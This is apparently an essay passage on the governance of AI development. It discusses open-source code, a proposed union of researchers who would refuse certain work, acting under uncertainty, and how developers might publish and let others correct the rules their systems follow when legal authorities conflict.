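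His criticism of a small elite is convincing, and it applies at least as well to today's AI companies as to a project run by the United Nations. But open code lets more people build AI without giving most people much say in whether it gets built. Someone without technical skills or expensive chips can't do much with the code, and can't stop others from using it dangerously. Having many developers may also make agreements harder to reach and give each developer a reason to take larger risks.

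Researchers can also use their influence by refusing to take part. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a "union of concerned computer scientists", whose members would not work for companies or governments that crossed certain lines. They think it would need to form soon, because researchers will lose most of their bargaining power once AI can do their jobs. Refusing to build something is easier to justify than building it on everyone's behalf, since nobody is entitled to a particular researcher's labour. A union that demanded particular values for AI systems would need a better claim to speak for other people.

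If researchers do nothing until the public has decided, their inaction also affects how AI develops. Ord compares governments that are unsure when AI will arrive to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year. If the mayor carries on as usual until the eruption starts, only crude responses will be left.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example of a problem that AI developers can't avoid. Suppose an AI system has instructions to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. If the developers never decide what the system should do, its response will depend on what its training happened to teach it.

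The developers therefore have to make some choice, but this doesn't entitle them to make it in secret or permanently. They could publish their rule and the reasons for it, test whether the system follows it, and change it if a legislature or court decides otherwise. That wouldn't give them the authority of an elected government, but it would let other people correct them.
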